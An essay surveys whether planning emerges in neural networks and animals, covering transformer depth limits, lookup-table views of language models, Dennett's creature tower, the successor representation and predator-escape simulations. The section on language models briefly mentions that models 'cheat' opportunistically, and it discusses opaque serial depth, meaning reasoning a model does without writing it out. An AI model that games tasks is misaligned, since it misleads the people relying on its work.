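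A network does many calculations at once, so the number of sequential steps matters as well as the total number of calculations. If the destination is ten streets away, a breadth-first search takes ten rounds, because the network can mark all the junctions at a given distance in one round. The tree search could also finish in ten rounds, but only by holding every sequence of turns in memory. At 2 bits per turn, that takes about 148 kilobytes, which is more than Vendrov's 100 kilobytes. At fifteen turns, the 14 million sequences take 54 megabytes.

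Looking up a response in a table takes little time, but the table takes up a huge amount of space. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, note that a circuit can compute any function by listing the right output for every possible input. The circuit's depth, which they measure as the longest chain of elementary operations with at most two inputs each, is only about the length of the input, but its size grows exponentially. One forward pass of Gemma 3 27B, an open language model from Google, has a depth of at most 11,662. If some widely believed conjectures hold, circuits of low depth can't in general solve planning problems with chance outcomes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore expect a network of limited depth to struggle to do much planning in one pass.

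The number of serial steps a model can take without writing anything has stayed fairly limited. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* puts this depth at 17,000 or less for every open model that reasons in words, with little growth in recent years. Developers have added steps mainly by having models write out more reasoning. A looped network, which runs the same layers several times, could take many more steps without writing anything, and that would weaken Vendrov's argument.

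But even a few layers can cover a small map. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its task was to determine which points in a graph, such as junctions in a town, are connected by some path. They proved that L layers are enough if no two connected points are more than 3ᴸ steps apart. The first layer can find all pairs within three steps of each other. The second can join three of those stretches to cover nine steps, and the third reaches 27. Three layers would therefore be enough to establish at least that a route of ten streets exists.

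### What training actually finds

Training doesn't always produce an exact method, even in a network large enough to carry one out. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 points to tell which points were joined by a path. The networks were almost perfect on new random graphs, but got almost none right when a graph consisted of two separate chains of ten points. No path in those chains is longer than nine steps, so two layers should have been enough. The networks had learned the heuristic that two points are probably connected if both have many direct links.

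The training graphs determined which method the transformers learned. When many graphs contain paths too long for the network, the exact method misses those connections and gradient descent strengthens the heuristic, but when the paths are short enough, gradient descent strengthens the exact method. Ye and colleagues then trained only on graphs with short enough paths, and both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the exact method.

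This supports Vendrov where a problem is too big for the budget, but it counts against any broader claim that gradient descent avoids systematic procedures, because here it found one that fitted the budget. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports similarly mixed results. With the right training examples, small transformers learned to store, for each point in a graph, the set of points reachable from it, and to merge these sets from layer to layer. Transformers struggled on larger graphs, regardless of model size and even when they could write down intermediate steps.

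### Where Vendrov expects search anyway

Vendrov's argument allows for goal-directed behaviour without search. Gradient descent could produce controllers that work like a thermostat but are far more complex, including ones in which a higher controller sets the targets for a lower one.

He also expects search in places with few regularities, such as mazes that change every time. A memorised route is useless in a new maze, so a network loses little by using its computation for search. But new maps favour search only if rules of thumb learned on earlier maps fail on them. Ye and colleagues' graphs also changed every time, and their networks still learned a shortcut, because well-connected points in a random graph are usually linked.

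Vendrov makes another exception for evolution because, as Hubinger and colleagues also noted, a genome has to specify a brain with little information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, and a brain has something like 100 trillion connections. Even if the whole genome were used only to wire the brain, it would have one bit for about every 17,000 connections. Vendrov sees no comparable limit in current training but thinks one could appear, for example if engineers spread training over many computers with slow links between them.

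One reader thought Vendrov overstated the role of the genome. The reader argued that the usefulness of search is enough to explain why people have it, since people can build steam engines without first evolving over generations to be better at building them. Vendrov attributed human success to language and imitation, which let people pool knowledge across space and time. The reader thought this was compatible with the argument for search, because someone has to invent the steam engine before culture can preserve its design.

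### Facts and words

In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), Wentworth replied that Vendrov had the wrong picture of search, because an efficient search examines few whole plans and so need not use much computation. Vendrov answered that such a process is barely search. People solving a problem may evaluate a few dozen possibilities, whereas a program running A* on a realistic problem evaluates millions. In the extreme case, Gauss–Jordan elimination solves a set of linear equations without trying any candidate solutions, and Vendrov found it strange to call that a search.

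Much of this dispute is over the definition of "search". Vendrov considers a process more search-like the more candidates it evaluates, while Wentworth's criterion is that it accepts a wide range of goals and returns a plan. Suppose a courier thinks about the river and the bridges and arrives at the best route without considering another. The courier has searched in Wentworth's sense but hardly at all in Vendrov's, and evidence about the courier's brain could not settle which of them is right. The same disagreement arose over whether AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, is still searching when its network picks a move without the usual search through positions. Vendrov expected that the network alone does not search, and a reader with a broader definition was sure that it does. *Searching for Search*, a later essay, concluded that "we don't even know what 'search' is".

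They also disagreed about facts, and Vendrov conceded some points. He accepted that general methods for generating heuristics, such as dropping constraints from a problem, are a strong reason to expect networks to learn something like A* despite the extra computation. He also agreed that reusing a search on its own subproblems strengthens the case, but only for networks that can loop, which standard transformers can't.

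He still rejected the compression argument. According to Wentworth, training tends to find policies that leave many weights free to take any value. If so, Vendrov asked, why can't engineers shrink GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion weights, by a factor of 10 or 100? In practice they could manage about 2 before performance fell sharply. (Much smaller networks have since matched GPT-3 on standard tests, but their developers trained them on more text, so they may not be compressed versions of the same policy.)

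Lucius Bushnaq, another participant, replied that a factor of 2 is a lot. It would leave about 87 billion weights free, and each of them multiplies the number of settings that work, by Wentworth's way of counting. The freedom may also lie in combinations of weights, in which case engineers can't simply delete the spare ones. Bushnaq's unfinished mathematics suggested that small weights and low complexity are linked. Vendrov said that if the two turned out to exert roughly the same pressure, it would be "definitely a crux for me".

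### Language models as giant lookup tables

An essay posted on LessWrong in March 2026 applies the idea of stored responses to language models. Its author would have predicted in 2019 that systems as capable as today's would pursue their goals ruthlessly, and was struck that they mostly don't seem to. The essay's explanation is that a language model resembles a giant lookup table whose entries are *circuits*, small pieces of the network that each carry out a short calculation. On each forward pass, a quick selection process picks the circuits that suit the situation. The same neurons can take part in many circuits (superposition), so a wide network might hold an enormous number of them. The author's "extremely speculative" guess is somewhat under a quadrillion for a model with a trillion weights.

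The essay's evidence is informal. Models working on a hard problem often seem to try one approach after another, and less often seem to use the details of a failure to work out a better strategy. Their cheating tends to look opportunistic rather than part of a larger plan.

Some firmer evidence for shallow computation comes from *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, which finds that a language model's loss falls in inverse proportion to its number of layers. This is probably because many layers do similar work and average out one another's errors, rather than each building on the last as in a long chain of reasoning. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) attributes models' comparisons of quantities to separate heuristics for the number and the unit. By its own account, though, its methods can't rule out exact calculation,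 and a model may use both.

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) makes a related claim, about behaviour alone, that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contained sufficiently similar tasks. If so, a task's rarity should predict failure better for models than for people. For instance, a slight change to the rules of chess should reduce a model's skill much more than a human player's. The essay reports no test of this prediction. It also allows a model to succeed at a rare task by breaking it into common ones, so the theory can accommodate almost any success unless somebody specifies beforehand which tasks can be broken up.

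Several readers of the March essay accepted that the circuits are shallow but disagreed with the conclusion. One thought the author had badly overestimated how many circuits would fit, because they have to share weights as well as neurons. This reader expected much shorter circuits running in series, with each one's output determining which runs next, and thought a large enough structure of this kind could be very agentic. Another pointed out that each human thought also comes from fairly crude mechanisms, and that people get a lot done by combining thoughts.

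Looking down a street to see whether it leads to a new junction is a trivial step, but a courier who also lists the junctions already visited and returns to the last untried street after each dead end needs nothing else to search the whole town. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) analyses a network that explores a graph in much this way, writing down one move at a time. On each pass, the network works out which neighbouring points are within a certain distance of the goal and which it has already visited. The March essay's author conceded that long written reasoning might make the lookup-table picture irrelevant.

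Readers also argued about how much a model can remember between steps. Each pass produces one *token*, a word or word fragment, which on one estimate carries about ten bits. That would be very little for a search to carry from one step to the next, but a transformer has far more memory than this because it can also read its own internal activity at earlier tokens. Once an early layer has computed a result at one token, later layers can use it at every token that follows, even if the text never mentions it. The number of steps is still limited, because information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so any chain of calculation that bypasses the written text must end at the top layer.

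### Whole lives and single examples

One participant in the same discussion suggested another reason why evolution might produce general mechanisms more readily than gradient descent does. Natural selection acts on a mutation's total effect over an animal's life. Suppose one mutation improves an animal's chances by 0.01 per cent in each of a thousand situations it will meet, and another improves them by 1 per cent in a single situation. The general mutation adds about 10 per cent over a lifetime, ten times as much as the specific one. Gradient descent adjusts each weight to improve results on particular examples, so it may accumulate narrow fixes and miss changes that help only across a wide range of situations.

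The contrast is less sharp than it sounds. Gradient descent averages its corrections over each of many batches, so a change that helps slightly on most examples also accumulates. Another participant objected that natural selection mostly produces rather narrow intelligence, with humans and a few other clever animals as the exceptions. The person who made the suggestion also noted that what people learn within their lifetimes looks much like a bag of heuristics, and thought that this kind of learning resembles gradient descent more closely than evolution does.

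## The case that deliberation is assembled by degrees from reactions

There may be intermediate cases between search and stored responses. Reactions can combine into a system that proposes and weighs options a little, and selection can improve that system in small steps until it clearly deliberates. This view draws heavily on the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued in 1960 that evolution, learning and thought all work by trial and error.

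### Trial and error moves inside

Campbell called the common process "blind variation and selective retention". It requires a source of variation, a consistent way to select among the variants, and a way to preserve the ones selected. Natural selection has all three. So does trial-and-error learning, as when a cat claws at everything in its cage until a latch opens, and remembers the latch next time.

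"Blind" here means that the successful trials were no better informed at the outset than the failures, though the trials need not be random. Campbell (1997) repeats his reasoning in *From Evolutionary Epistemology Via Selection Theory to a Sociology of Scientific Validity*, a retrospective published after his death. Living things learned a huge amount about their surroundings between some virus-like ancestor and a modern physicist. If they had foreseen each advance, it would only have used knowledge they already had, so real gains must have come from going beyond what anyone or anything could foresee.

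Campbell argued that people looking for a door don't usually blunder about because they use shortcuts, which contain knowledge from earlier blind trials and also involve quicker and safer blind trials of their own. Cziko (1995), in *The Development and Functioning of Thought*, gives the example of a blind man trying to get out of a strange house. At first he feels his way along the walls and may fall down the stairs. With a long cane, he can tap the space ahead. With a sensor that turns distance into a musical tone, he can scan a whole room from one spot and hear the pitch drop sharply at an open doorway. He never knows in advance where the door is, but a wrong guess now only wastes a moment, whereas before it could make him fall.

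The Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work, explains Campbell's term for such a shortcut, *vicarious selector*, as retained knowledge that selects among new trials before the environment can. Pain is a simple example, because a small burn makes an animal give up a behaviour that might otherwise have killed it. Selectors can themselves vary and undergo selection, so Campbell pictured them as a nested hierarchy.

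Campbell's claim that all gains in knowledge start with blind trials is hard to test, because he could count any part of a search that isn't blind as knowledge from an earlier one. His claim that every shortcut also contains blind trials of its own is easier to test, and gradient descent looks like a counterexample. Each of its steps is a reaction, with no variants to choose between. Campbell could reply that the mathematicians behind the method found it through blind trial and error, but that would explain only where the method came from, not show that it contains blind trials.

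Gabora (2013) objects that creative thought doesn't fit the scheme either. When an artist makes a series of sketches, as Picasso did for *Guernica*, each sketch changes the standards by which the artist judges the next. The sketches therefore don't compete under the same conditions, as animals in one generation do.

Neither objection affects the more modest claim that an animal can do some of its trial and error internally instead of by acting, and that even this can save it from harm.

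### Dennett's four creatures

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the idea in "Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away" (1975). The law of effect, from the psychologist Edward Thorndike, holds that animals repeat acts that turn out well and drop those that don't. According to Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Dennett argued that a process of generating and testing must lie beneath every adaptive improvement. Dennett later arranged the ways of doing this into a tower, with a different kind of creature on each floor. Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, describes them:

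- *Darwinian creatures* cannot adjust their behaviour through experience. Trial and error takes place across generations, as the variants that behave badly die out.
- *Skinnerian creatures*, named after B. F. Skinner, add learning from consequences. They try out actions in the world, and built-in rewards make them repeat the ones that work. An early mistake can still kill them.
- *Popperian creatures* add a test before the act. The philosopher Karl Popper wrote that this lets our hypotheses die in our stead. Trial and error takes place in what Dennett calls an inner environment.
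- *Gregorian creatures*, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, add tools that other individuals have developed, above all words. Much of the trial and error took place in other people's lives. Somebody who picks up a pair of scissors benefits from all the work that went into designing them.

A Popperian creature's inner environment has to contain a lot of information about the outer one, or testing actions in it would be useless. It need not be a replica, which Dennett jokes would have a little stove in the head, hot enough to burn a little finger.

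Inner search belongs to the Popperian floor, so the gradual view depends on steps between that floor and the Skinnerian one below. In *Comment to Clatterbuck*, Dennett (2018) concedes that he had said too little about these steps and sketches how they might work. He writes that all four creatures are caricatures and that real animals can fall between them. Some may rank their options by the feelings each immediately arouses. For example, a rat that falls ill once after eating an unfamiliar food will avoid it from then on, which psychologists call the Garcia effect. The smell puts the rat off before it takes a bite.

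In a sense the rat has tested the option without trying it. But it hasn't worked out what would happen if it ate, and an experimenter can easily trick it by putting the smell on harmless food. Dennett calls this a "cheap substitute" for a model with more understanding. He thinks people use the same substitute when they reject a hypothesis because they dislike the sound of it.

Godfrey-Smith thinks Dennett sometimes counts animals as Popperian too easily. In places, Dennett requires only that information from the environment filter an animal's actions before it first performs them. Classical conditioning would then be enough, as when a dog learns that a bell comes before food and starts to salivate at the bell. Godfrey-Smith argues that trial and error has moved inside the animal only if something in it assesses consequences. He is unsure whether any animals except people meet this standard,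 though some mammals and birds might.

He also doubts that the tower's upper floors come in a fixed order. The evidence for the order of the lower floors is fairly good. A 2013 review by Perry, Barron and Cheng found reports of classical conditioning in most major groups of animals with a left and a right side, including in a worm with 302 neurons. It found reports of learning from consequences in far fewer groups, all of which could also learn by classical conditioning. This difference makes sense because a few neurons that strengthen their connections when they fire together are enough for classical conditioning, while learning from consequences also requires some way for the results of an act to change later behaviour.

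Beyond that point, Godfrey-Smith describes several improvements that come in no fixed order. Bees can learn to choose the larger of two objects and apply the rule to sizes they have never seen. An animal that understands causes might see the wind shake fruit from a branch and realise that it could shake the branch itself. Animals can also learn from one another. Inner testing might build on one or several of these abilities, so different lineages could have approached it by different routes.

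A new ability also has to fit on top of the old ones. Dennett describes beavers that hate the sound of running water and will plaster mud over a loudspeaker that plays a recording of it. He argues that evolution can easily fine-tune existing special-purpose routines like this, but can make a major change only by adding a layer of control that overrides them. Brooks built his robots by adding layers in the same way. If brains evolved like this, an animal could plan in one part of its life and react in most others.

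### Tendrils and ant trails

Sourbut's division of a decision into proposing, promoting and acting doesn't require a brain. In *Deliberation Everywhere*, he treats natural selection, which fits these steps, as the original deliberator. Natural selection works only because random changes sometimes help and what has worked before may work again. Both assumptions are weak, but they have held often enough for life to last billions of years, even though most lineages have died out.

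A climbing plant does something similar within days. Its tendrils sweep about and reach possible routes upward. Touching a firm support or finding more light tests a route, and the plant promotes a good one by growing along it and coiling round the support. *Adaptive Behavior and Learning* explains light-seeking in plants with three mechanisms, each of them a reaction: the stem grows upward, the tip bends towards light, and the tip circles until something blocks it. The book acknowledges that there is no real need to talk of variation and selection here, since all the parts can be seen directly.

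Each forager's path in an ant colony is a candidate route to food. An ant that finds good food lays a chemical trail on the way home, and other workers follow the trail and add to it until a dense line of ants runs to the best source. *Deliberation Everywhere* points out that no individual ant has to compare two paths for this to work. The colony as a whole compares them, even though each ant may only be reacting.

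Ants and tendrils show that reactions can add up to deliberation, but only the kind that involves trying each option in the world. An ant has to walk each path and a tendril has to reach each support. In Dennett's scheme, the colony is closer to a Skinnerian creature than to a Popperian one. To produce an inner search, evolution would also have to produce a way to compare untried paths.

### Better proposals in place of more tests

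Moss climbs trees by spreading in all directions, and the patches that land in good places do best. A climbing plant explores the same space far faster, which *Deliberation Everywhere* attributes largely to better proposals for where to grow. Its tendrils tend to grow upward, rarely double back because they keep their heading, and bend towards the light. Ants are faster still, because they can smell food from a distance and a chemical trail takes far fewer resources to make than a stem.

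A system with better proposals has to test fewer of them. If one proposal in a hundred is good, it has to test a hundred on average to find a good one, but if half are good, it has to test only two. When nearly all of them are good, testing may take more effort than it saves.

Gradient descent is the limiting case, with one good proposal and no comparison. In a network with a million weights, a small random change to all of them typically affects the loss about a thousandth as much as an equally long step along the gradient, and half the time it makes the loss worse. It would take about 10²³ random tries to find a direction that did even a hundredth as well as the gradient.

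However, the gradient is the best direction only for a very small step. Over longer distances the loss surface curves, so the steepest way down may not lead towards the lowest point. *Deliberation Everywhere* notes that engineers sometimes evaluate several step sizes before choosing one, which brings back a little deliberation.

The same exchange can happen inside a single animal or network. After twenty years in the town, a courier may need to weigh far fewer routes, and a strong chess network might likewise find good moves with little or no look-ahead.

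### A table that does part of a map's work

Computational neuroscience provides an intermediate design that is simple enough to work through with numbers. In 1993 Peter Dayan described the *successor representation*, a table M that stores which places tend to follow from which. For a learner that starts at s and behaves in its usual way, the entry for another place s′ is

M(s, s′) = P₀ + γP₁ + γ²P₂ + …

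where Pₜ is the probability of being at s′ after t steps. The entry is the number of visits to s′ that the learner can expect, with later visits counting for less. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less.

The learner keeps a separate list, r, of the reward at each place. It works out the value of every place by multiplying the two together:

V = M r

For each place, this means multiplying each entry in its row of M by the reward at the corresponding place and adding the results.

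Picture a rat in a maze with one-way doors. From the entrance it can turn left into room A or right into room C. The left-hand route goes A, B, F, and the right-hand route goes C, D, E, F. There is food worth 10 in room F. If γ is 0.9, and the rat has explored both routes, the rows of M for the first room on each side are:

| Starting in | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
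| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |

Room A is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and room C is worth 7.29, so the rat turns left.

An experimenter now moves the food to room D. The experimenter shows the rat that F is empty, then places the rat directly in D, where it finds the food. The rat has to update only its list of rewards. Room A is now worth nothing and room C is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the rat turns right on its next run, although it has never walked from C to food in D. A model-free rat that had stored only the values 8.1 and 7.29 would still turn left at first.

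Next the experimenter puts the food back in F, lets the rat see it there, and locks the door between B and F. The rat should take the longer route through C. But the entry for getting from A to F is still 0.81, so the rat turns left and gets stuck in B.

The rat relearns M from the steps it takes. After each step, it adjusts the row for the room it has just left, using the row for the room it has entered. The new row should be 1 for the old room itself, plus 0.9 times the next room's row. Even if the rat corrects a row completely every time, the news travels slowly:

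1. On the first run after the change, the step from A to B leaves A's row as it was, because B's row still has 0.9 for F. The rat then finds the locked door, and B's entry for F drops to 0.
2. At the start of the second run, room A is still worth 8.1, so the rat turns left again. This time the step from A to B brings A's entry for F down to 0.
3. On the third run the rat turns right.

A rat with a map would have ruled out the door and turned right on the second run. A rat with this table would also have turned right if it had replayed the step from A to B in memory after the first run, because A's entry would have fallen to 0 before the second. Replay is a small addition that brings the design a little closer to planning.

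The successor representation doesn't fit neatly under either search or stored responses. The rat compares two options and values each by what lies ahead, so it deliberates and, loosely speaking, looks ahead. But it never forms the sequence A, B, F. Instead, it looks up in a stored table how much it can expect to visit F.

The route is still there in a hidden form. If T is the table of probabilities for going from each place to the next, then

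T = (I − M⁻¹) / γ

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An observer could therefore recover the rat's usual moves from M, much as someone could redraw the town's streets from the courier's table. The rat doesn't do this calculation.

Because M reflects the rat's habits, it also fails for some new goals. Suppose room D has a side door into a room G that the rat has seen but never enters. C's entry for G is 0, so if the food moves to G, the table gives the rat no reason to turn right. A rat with a complete map would go straight to G.

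### Is there a line to draw?

If designs like this exist, there may be no definite line between systems that search and systems that don't. *Searching for Search* suggests asking how a system narrows its options. Narrowing 2ᴺ possibilities to one takes N bits of information, and comparing complete candidates is only one way to get them. Chess masters remember groups of pieces as single units, which rules out most arrangements before they compare anything, though they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. A player can also look for threats that any good plan has to deal with, so that the candidates are threats rather than moves. An image classifier narrows an enormous range of pictures to one label, but few people would call that search.

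Engineers have settled on building systems that plan with an explicit model of the world and an explicit search over it. Alex Flint, an AI safety researcher, suspects that this is just one architecture among several. He imagines a computer that sends out simple robots every day to gather some resource, and each night copies the most successful ones. It is hard to say where such a system keeps its model or does its planning. To speed up the process, the computer could learn from the robots' videos to predict how well a new policy would do, then search for policies with good predictions. The system would then have an obvious model and an obvious search, both added to improve a process that had neither in any clear form.

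A continuous scale is a problem because everything has a place on it. By Sourbut's own account, a rock reacts, and with some ingenuity one could find proposals and promotion in almost anything. We don't learn how a system will behave by hearing that it lies somewhere between a rock and a parliament.

*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* similarly objects that defining agency as goal-directed behaviour doesn't, on its own, settle whether a thermostat is an agent. The paper proposes a stricter test, under which an organism deliberates when it weighs several goals in a situation where natural selection has not already fixed the response, for example because its ancestors never faced anything like it. The paper applies this test to bacteria that steer by the chemicals around them, so some very simple organisms still meet it.

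*Deliberation Everywhere* replies that every abstraction fails somewhere, but we need abstractions anyway. An ant colony on the surface of the sun would no longer be searching for food, but we can still describe colonies on Earth as searching. This is a fair defence of using the vocabulary, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the vocabulary is little help in making predictions.

A better answer is to name the intermediate design. The claim that a rat is partway to planning fits almost anything the rat might do. If we claim instead that it uses a successor representation without replay, we can predict that it will cope at once when the food moves to a room on one of its usual routes, but will waste at least one more run than a planner when a door further along is locked. If the rat copes equally well with both changes, the claim is wrong.

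### What each view predicts

The three views make different predictions about experiments on animals and networks:

| Test | Inner search | Stored responses and heuristics | Assembled by degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| New goal | Succeeds at once, if the model covers what the goal requires | Succeeds only if old responses or rules happen to suit the goal | Copes with some kinds of change and not others |
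| Extra thinking time | Keeps helping on hard problems | Helps little once the response is ready | Helps on some tasks, or stops helping early |
| Changing a prediction inside the system | Changes all the choices that depend on it | Has no effect, because predictions don't guide choices | Changes some choices and leaves related ones alone |

A new goal is a good test of planning only if familiar rules fail to reach it. A courier can reach many unfamiliar destinations by heading for the nearest bridge, so an experimenter should pick one for which the nearest bridge leads to a dead end. Failing the test doesn't prove that the courier can't plan, because a careful planner with half the map missing can also get lost.

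Extra time can help a system that doesn't search, because it can average several noisy guesses. A search can also get worse with more time if its model is poor, because errors build up as it looks further ahead. We can therefore learn more from which problems benefit than from whether extra time helps overall. Search should gain most where the solution depends on consequences many steps away, while averaging should help wherever the guesses are noisy, however short the solution.

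An experimenter who could edit the rat's memory could test how it chooses its turn in the maze. Suppose the food is in F and all the doors are open. If the rat plans with a map, erasing the door between B and F from the map makes it turn right at the entrance. If it uses a successor representation, setting B's entry for F to 0 doesn't affect that turn, because the rat chooses it using the rows for A and C. Lowering A's entry for F from 0.81 to 0.5 does make it turn right, because A is then worth only 5. If the rat has only stored "turn left", no edit to a prediction about F will affect the turn.

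Nobody can read a real brain or a large network this easily. Researchers often use a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a network's internal activity. *Searching for Search* warns that a probe for the safety of the king in chess may be detecting the number of pieces on the board instead. Changing the activity and watching what the network does gives stronger evidence, but it is hard to make a network treat the king as safe without disturbing much else. A negative result can also mislead, because the network may store its candidates in a form that the probe can't read, or it may be comparing threats while the experimenter looks for moves.

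## When planning pays, and whether small steps can reach it

Planning takes time and energy, so selection should favour it only where it improves results enough to make up for both. It also has to be reachable through small steps that each help, or at least do no harm, because evolution and training have no foresight.

### Predators, prey and bushes

In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) simulated a prey animal on a 15-by-15 grid that has to reach a safe cell at least fourteen moves away before a predator catches it. The predator starts in a random place and moves, on average, one and a half times as fast as the prey. It chases the prey three-quarters of the time and otherwise moves at random.

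Some of the prey plan, using an accurate map and an accurate model of how the predator behaves. Before every move, a planner imagines sequences of its own moves and the predator's replies, and favours the move that leads to the best imagined outcomes. Mugan and MacIver varied how many states it could imagine, from 1 to 5,000. With four directions to choose from, a planner that imagines 5,000 states can look only about six moves ahead.

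Other prey act from habit, using a library of complete paths that once brought a planner to safety. Each prey picks a path, preferring those that have worked for it before, and follows it to the end whatever the predator does.

The first set of simulations represents open water as an empty grid, where the prey can see between one and five cells ahead. Seeing further made planning more useful, but survival stayed at around 10 per cent or lower, and habit did about as well as the best planning at every visual range. Most of the successful paths looked alike and kept to the edges of the grid, so the prey could rely on a stored path instead of planning a new one each time.

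The second set represents land. The prey can see any distance unless an obstacle blocks its view, and the amount of clutter varies. Mugan and MacIver measured clutter by the entropy of the grid, which is 0 for an empty grid and rises as more cells hold obstacles. The obstacle counts below follow from their formula.

| Entropy | Obstacles among the 225 cells | Successful paths | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
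| 0.0–0.3 | 0 to 12 | Much alike | No significant difference between planning and habit |
| 0.4–0.6 | 18 to 33 | Varied | Planning clearly better |
| 0.7–0.9 | 43 to 71 | Much alike | No significant difference between planning and habit |

Even with moderate clutter, fewer than half of the planners survived on average. Malcolm MacIver explains the pattern in Northwestern Engineering's *Hunting in Savanna-like Landscapes May Have Poured Jet Fuel on Brain Evolution* (2020). In the open, an animal can only run away and hope to escape. In a dense thicket, it has few paths to choose from and can't see far enough to plan. With moderate clutter, each move can hide the animal or expose it. The simulated planners hid behind obstacles, sometimes shuffling back and forth until the predator had moved.

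Long sight mattered too. In the landscapes with the most varied paths, planners that Mugan and MacIver limited to seeing one, three or five cells ahead did no better than habitual prey with unlimited sight. These short-sighted planners often lost track of the predator and made fatal mistakes.

### From the grid to the shore

To relate the grids to real places, Mugan and MacIver compared the gaps between obstacles with published measurements of natural habitats. Planning gave a significant advantage in grids that resembled land, above all where open ground alternated with cover, as in a savanna, but not in grids that resembled coral reefs or a seabed with a few patches of seagrass.

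When vertebrates came ashore about 380 million years ago, the distance they could see grew roughly a hundredfold. *A short natural history of mental time travels* points out that most of what a fish can see is already within striking range, which favours very fast escape responses over contemplation. Mugan and MacIver suggest that the move onto land created the conditions in which planning is worthwhile.

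Reptiles are awkward for this account because many live on land and see well, but there is less evidence that they plan. Mugan and MacIver reply that the computation needed for planning grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead, so planning may also require a large brain or the faster nerve cells of a warm-blooded animal. They also think planning probably first evolved in calmer situations, such as working out a path round a predator's den, and only later helped in a chase.

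The simulation uses a weaker form of habit than it could have. The habitual prey looks up its whole route once, at the start, whereas the courier with a table looks up a new turn at every junction. Prey could respond to the predator without imagining any futures by following a rule such as "keep a bush between yourself and the predator". None in the simulation had such a rule, so part of the planners' advantage may come simply from tracking the predator. Comparing planners with each other avoids this problem because they all tracked the predator. At moderate levels of clutter, planners that imagined more states survived more often.

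Mugan and MacIver also tested a prey animal that acted mostly from habit and planned only as it entered and crossed well-connected areas, where many routes meet. It survived about as often as one that planned all the time. This lends some support to the view that deliberation evolved gradually, since an animal could gain most of the benefit by planning in a few places.

### An agent that pays for thinking

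Planning took the simulated prey no time. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) trained an agent that had to spend time to plan. The agent moves through a maze of 4 by 4 cells, and if it leaves by one edge, it comes back in at the opposite one. Each episode lasts 20 simulated seconds and has new walls and a new hidden goal. When the agent finds the goal, it earns a reward and restarts from a random cell. It earns another reward each time it returns to the goal before the episode ends.

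At each step the agent can move, which takes 400 milliseconds, or imagine a route, which takes 120. To imagine a route, it chooses up to eight moves as it would in reality and predicts where each one leads. The network then receives the imagined moves as an extra input, along with a prediction of whether they reached the goal. This gives the network more time to work with the information it has about the maze, but adds no new information. Imagining a route saves time if it shortens the journey by more than 0.3 of a step on average, because the agent could have moved that far in the same time.

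The agent is a *recurrent* network, so it carries internal activity over from one step to the next. Jensen and colleagues trained five copies on 8 million episodes each, drawn from 270 million possible mazes. The trained networks simulated a possible route on about 30 per cent of their steps, taking up roughly a tenth of their time. They did this more often at the start of a journey and when they were far from the goal.

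The networks imagined routes at useful times. They earned less reward when Jensen and colleagues stopped them from imagining routes, and also when they had to imagine the same number of routes at random moments. After imagining a route, a network became more likely to take the route's first step in reality if the route had reached the goal, and less likely if it had not.

Ninety-four people played the same game online, and they tended to think longer in situations where the network was more likely to imagine a route. The correlation was weak, at 0.19, and fell to 0.07 after controlling for distance to the goal.

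Jensen and colleagues built in the network's ability to imagine routes, including the maximum length of a route, the time this took and the channel that returned the result to the network. Training produced the predictions of where each move leads, the decision about when to imagine, and the way the result changed the next move. A network can therefore learn through gradient descent when a search is worth using, if one is available. The experiment doesn't address the harder question of whether gradient descent would build a search from nothing.

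### How learning turns a spike into a slope

*Towards Planning*, a thesis on robot control, starts from the hypothesis that planning developed out of the more primitive ability to react. One obstacle to this development is that a planner seems to need several parts at once: a model of what leads to what, a way to propose actions, and a way to compare their outcomes. If each part is useless without the others, a mutation that supplies only one of them brings no advantage.

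In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) simulated an extreme version of this problem, though their organisms don't plan. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, each present or absent. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations is useful. An organism with 19 connections right does no better than one with none right, so selection can't favour any organism over another until one gets all 20 right by chance.

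Hinton and Nowlan then let the organisms learn. Each of the 20 genes can now take one of three forms. A 1 makes the connection present, a 0 makes it absent, and a question mark leaves a switch for the organism to set during its life. The organism tries random settings of its switches, and if it finds the good network, it keeps those settings.

Getting some of the genes right now helps. An organism with ten correct genes and ten switches needs 1,024 tries on average, and each further gene that is correct from birth halves that number. If an organism has time for 1,000 tries, say, its chance of finding the good network is:

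| Correct genes | Switches | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 3% |
| 8 | 12 | 22% |
| 10 | 10 | 62% |
| 12 | 8 | 98% |

Organisms with more correct genes succeed more often, and usually sooner, so they leave more offspring. The spike is where it always was, but a slope now leads up to it. (A single wrong gene still rules out success, because the organism can't change a connection that its genes have fixed.)

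The genes spread because they make the learning easier, not because anything an organism learns passes into them. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed this kind of process, now called the Baldwin effect, in 1896. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, says that learning gives value to a partial set of the required genes, which would otherwise be useless.

In the simulation, the learning population found the good network after producing far fewer than a million organisms. Evolution without learning never found it. Even if it had, the network would have been hard to keep, because mating with almost any partner breaks up a combination of 20 genes. Hinton and Nowlan calculate that without learning, an organism with the good combination would have, on average, fewer than one offspring that shared it, so the combination would die out. Learning raises that average above one.

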